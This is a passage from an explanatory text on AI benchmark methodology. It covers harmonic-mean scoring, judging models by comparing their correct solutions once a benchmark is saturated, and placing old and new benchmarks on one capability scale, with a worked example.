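When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 44.8%. These scores are harmonic means, which give more weight to a model's worst tasks. For example, scores of 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. By the ordinary average, the two best scores were 23.9% and 54.2%. The choice of average also affected the ranking. DeepSeek R1 beat every general-purpose model by the ordinary average but fell behind two of them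 by the harmonic mean, because it scored zero on two tasks. All of these models are now old, so their scores don't show whether the benchmark still separates today's best models.

The reference reasoning model scored 20.2%, less than half of o3-mini's score. Some of that gap could come from how the benchmark was constructed, and Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison between reference models and others may not be possible. They expect this to matter less once newer versions of the reference models appear. That is plausible, but Phang and colleagues' results suggest that a newer version could keep some of the disadvantage if it shares much of its training with the old one.

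They also argue that tasks which are hard for one reasoning model will be hard for others, because developers build these models in such similar ways. Their results support this. The limit of 70% applied only to the reference models, but o3-mini exceeded it on just 4 of the 23 tasks and DeepSeek R1 on 3. The tasks were therefore hard for other models too, but these results don't show that they were equally hard, which a fair ranking would require.

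### Judging how models solve the items

A benchmark can still be informative when every model passes, because the models may solve the items differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether a language model can tell from two models' correct solutions which model is more capable.

The researchers simulated saturation with past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They treated an item as saturated if the three strongest models of the earlier group all solved it. The judge saw only correct solutions to those items. The researchers used the remaining, harder items to measure the true abilities that the method had to predict.

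Showing the judge two solutions at a time and asking for a comparison worked best of the several methods tried for reading the solutions. Its average squared error was 0.26, compared with about 1.37 for a baseline that used no solutions. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. Neither scoring one solution at a time nor predicting from features such as length did significantly better than the baseline.

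However, the baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

The method also depends on access to the models' reasoning. Without it, the error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many companies don't reveal their models' full reasoning, so outside testers could often use only the weaker version.

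A more serious problem is that the method is least reliable when a new type of model appears, which is also when a designer most needs to know how much has changed. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested.

### Putting old and new benchmarks on one scale

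When a designer replaces a saturated benchmark, the new scores are usually not comparable with the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) address this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They apply the item response curve from the first section to whole benchmarks, with C for a model's capability and D for a benchmark's difficulty:

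score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Not every model has to take every benchmark, because models that took two benchmarks connect them.

Suppose an old ledger benchmark has D = 1, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and a = 3 for both. Model X took only the old one and scored 82%. Solving the formula for C gives 1 + ln(0.82/0.18)/3, or about 1.51. Model Y took both. It scored 95% on the old one, so its C is about 1.98, and 40% on the new one, which puts the new benchmark's difficulty at about 2.12. Model Z took only the new one and scored 60%, so its C is about 2.25. The C values of X and Z can now be compared, although the two models have no benchmark in common.

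The weak point is Y's score of 95%, which is close to the old benchmark's ceiling. If Y had scored 97%, its C would be 2.16, and Z's would rise by 0.18 to 2.43. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so a 2-point change in Y's score shifts Z by the equivalent of roughly four months of progress. Near the ceiling, small differences in score correspond to large differences in C, which is also why items that nearly every model passes carry little information.

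Scores near zero cause a similar problem, since they fit a hard benchmark about as well as an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them.

A single scale also hides differences in models' strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, but several did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on that test. If the old benchmark mostly tests coding and the new one doesn't, a change in the linked score may reflect the different mix of skills being tested.

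Linking also can't rank models that reach the ceiling of every benchmark they take. It keeps old comparisons usable, but a designer still needs new items hard enough to separate those models.

A generator makes the link easier to build because it can still produce items at the old settings. Whenever the ledger designer adds a harder setting, several models can attempt new items at both the old and new values of d. The link is most precise if those models score well away from the floor and ceiling on both settings, such as 80% on the old one and 30% on the new one. The designer should therefore add the harder setting before the best models reach the ceiling of the current one.
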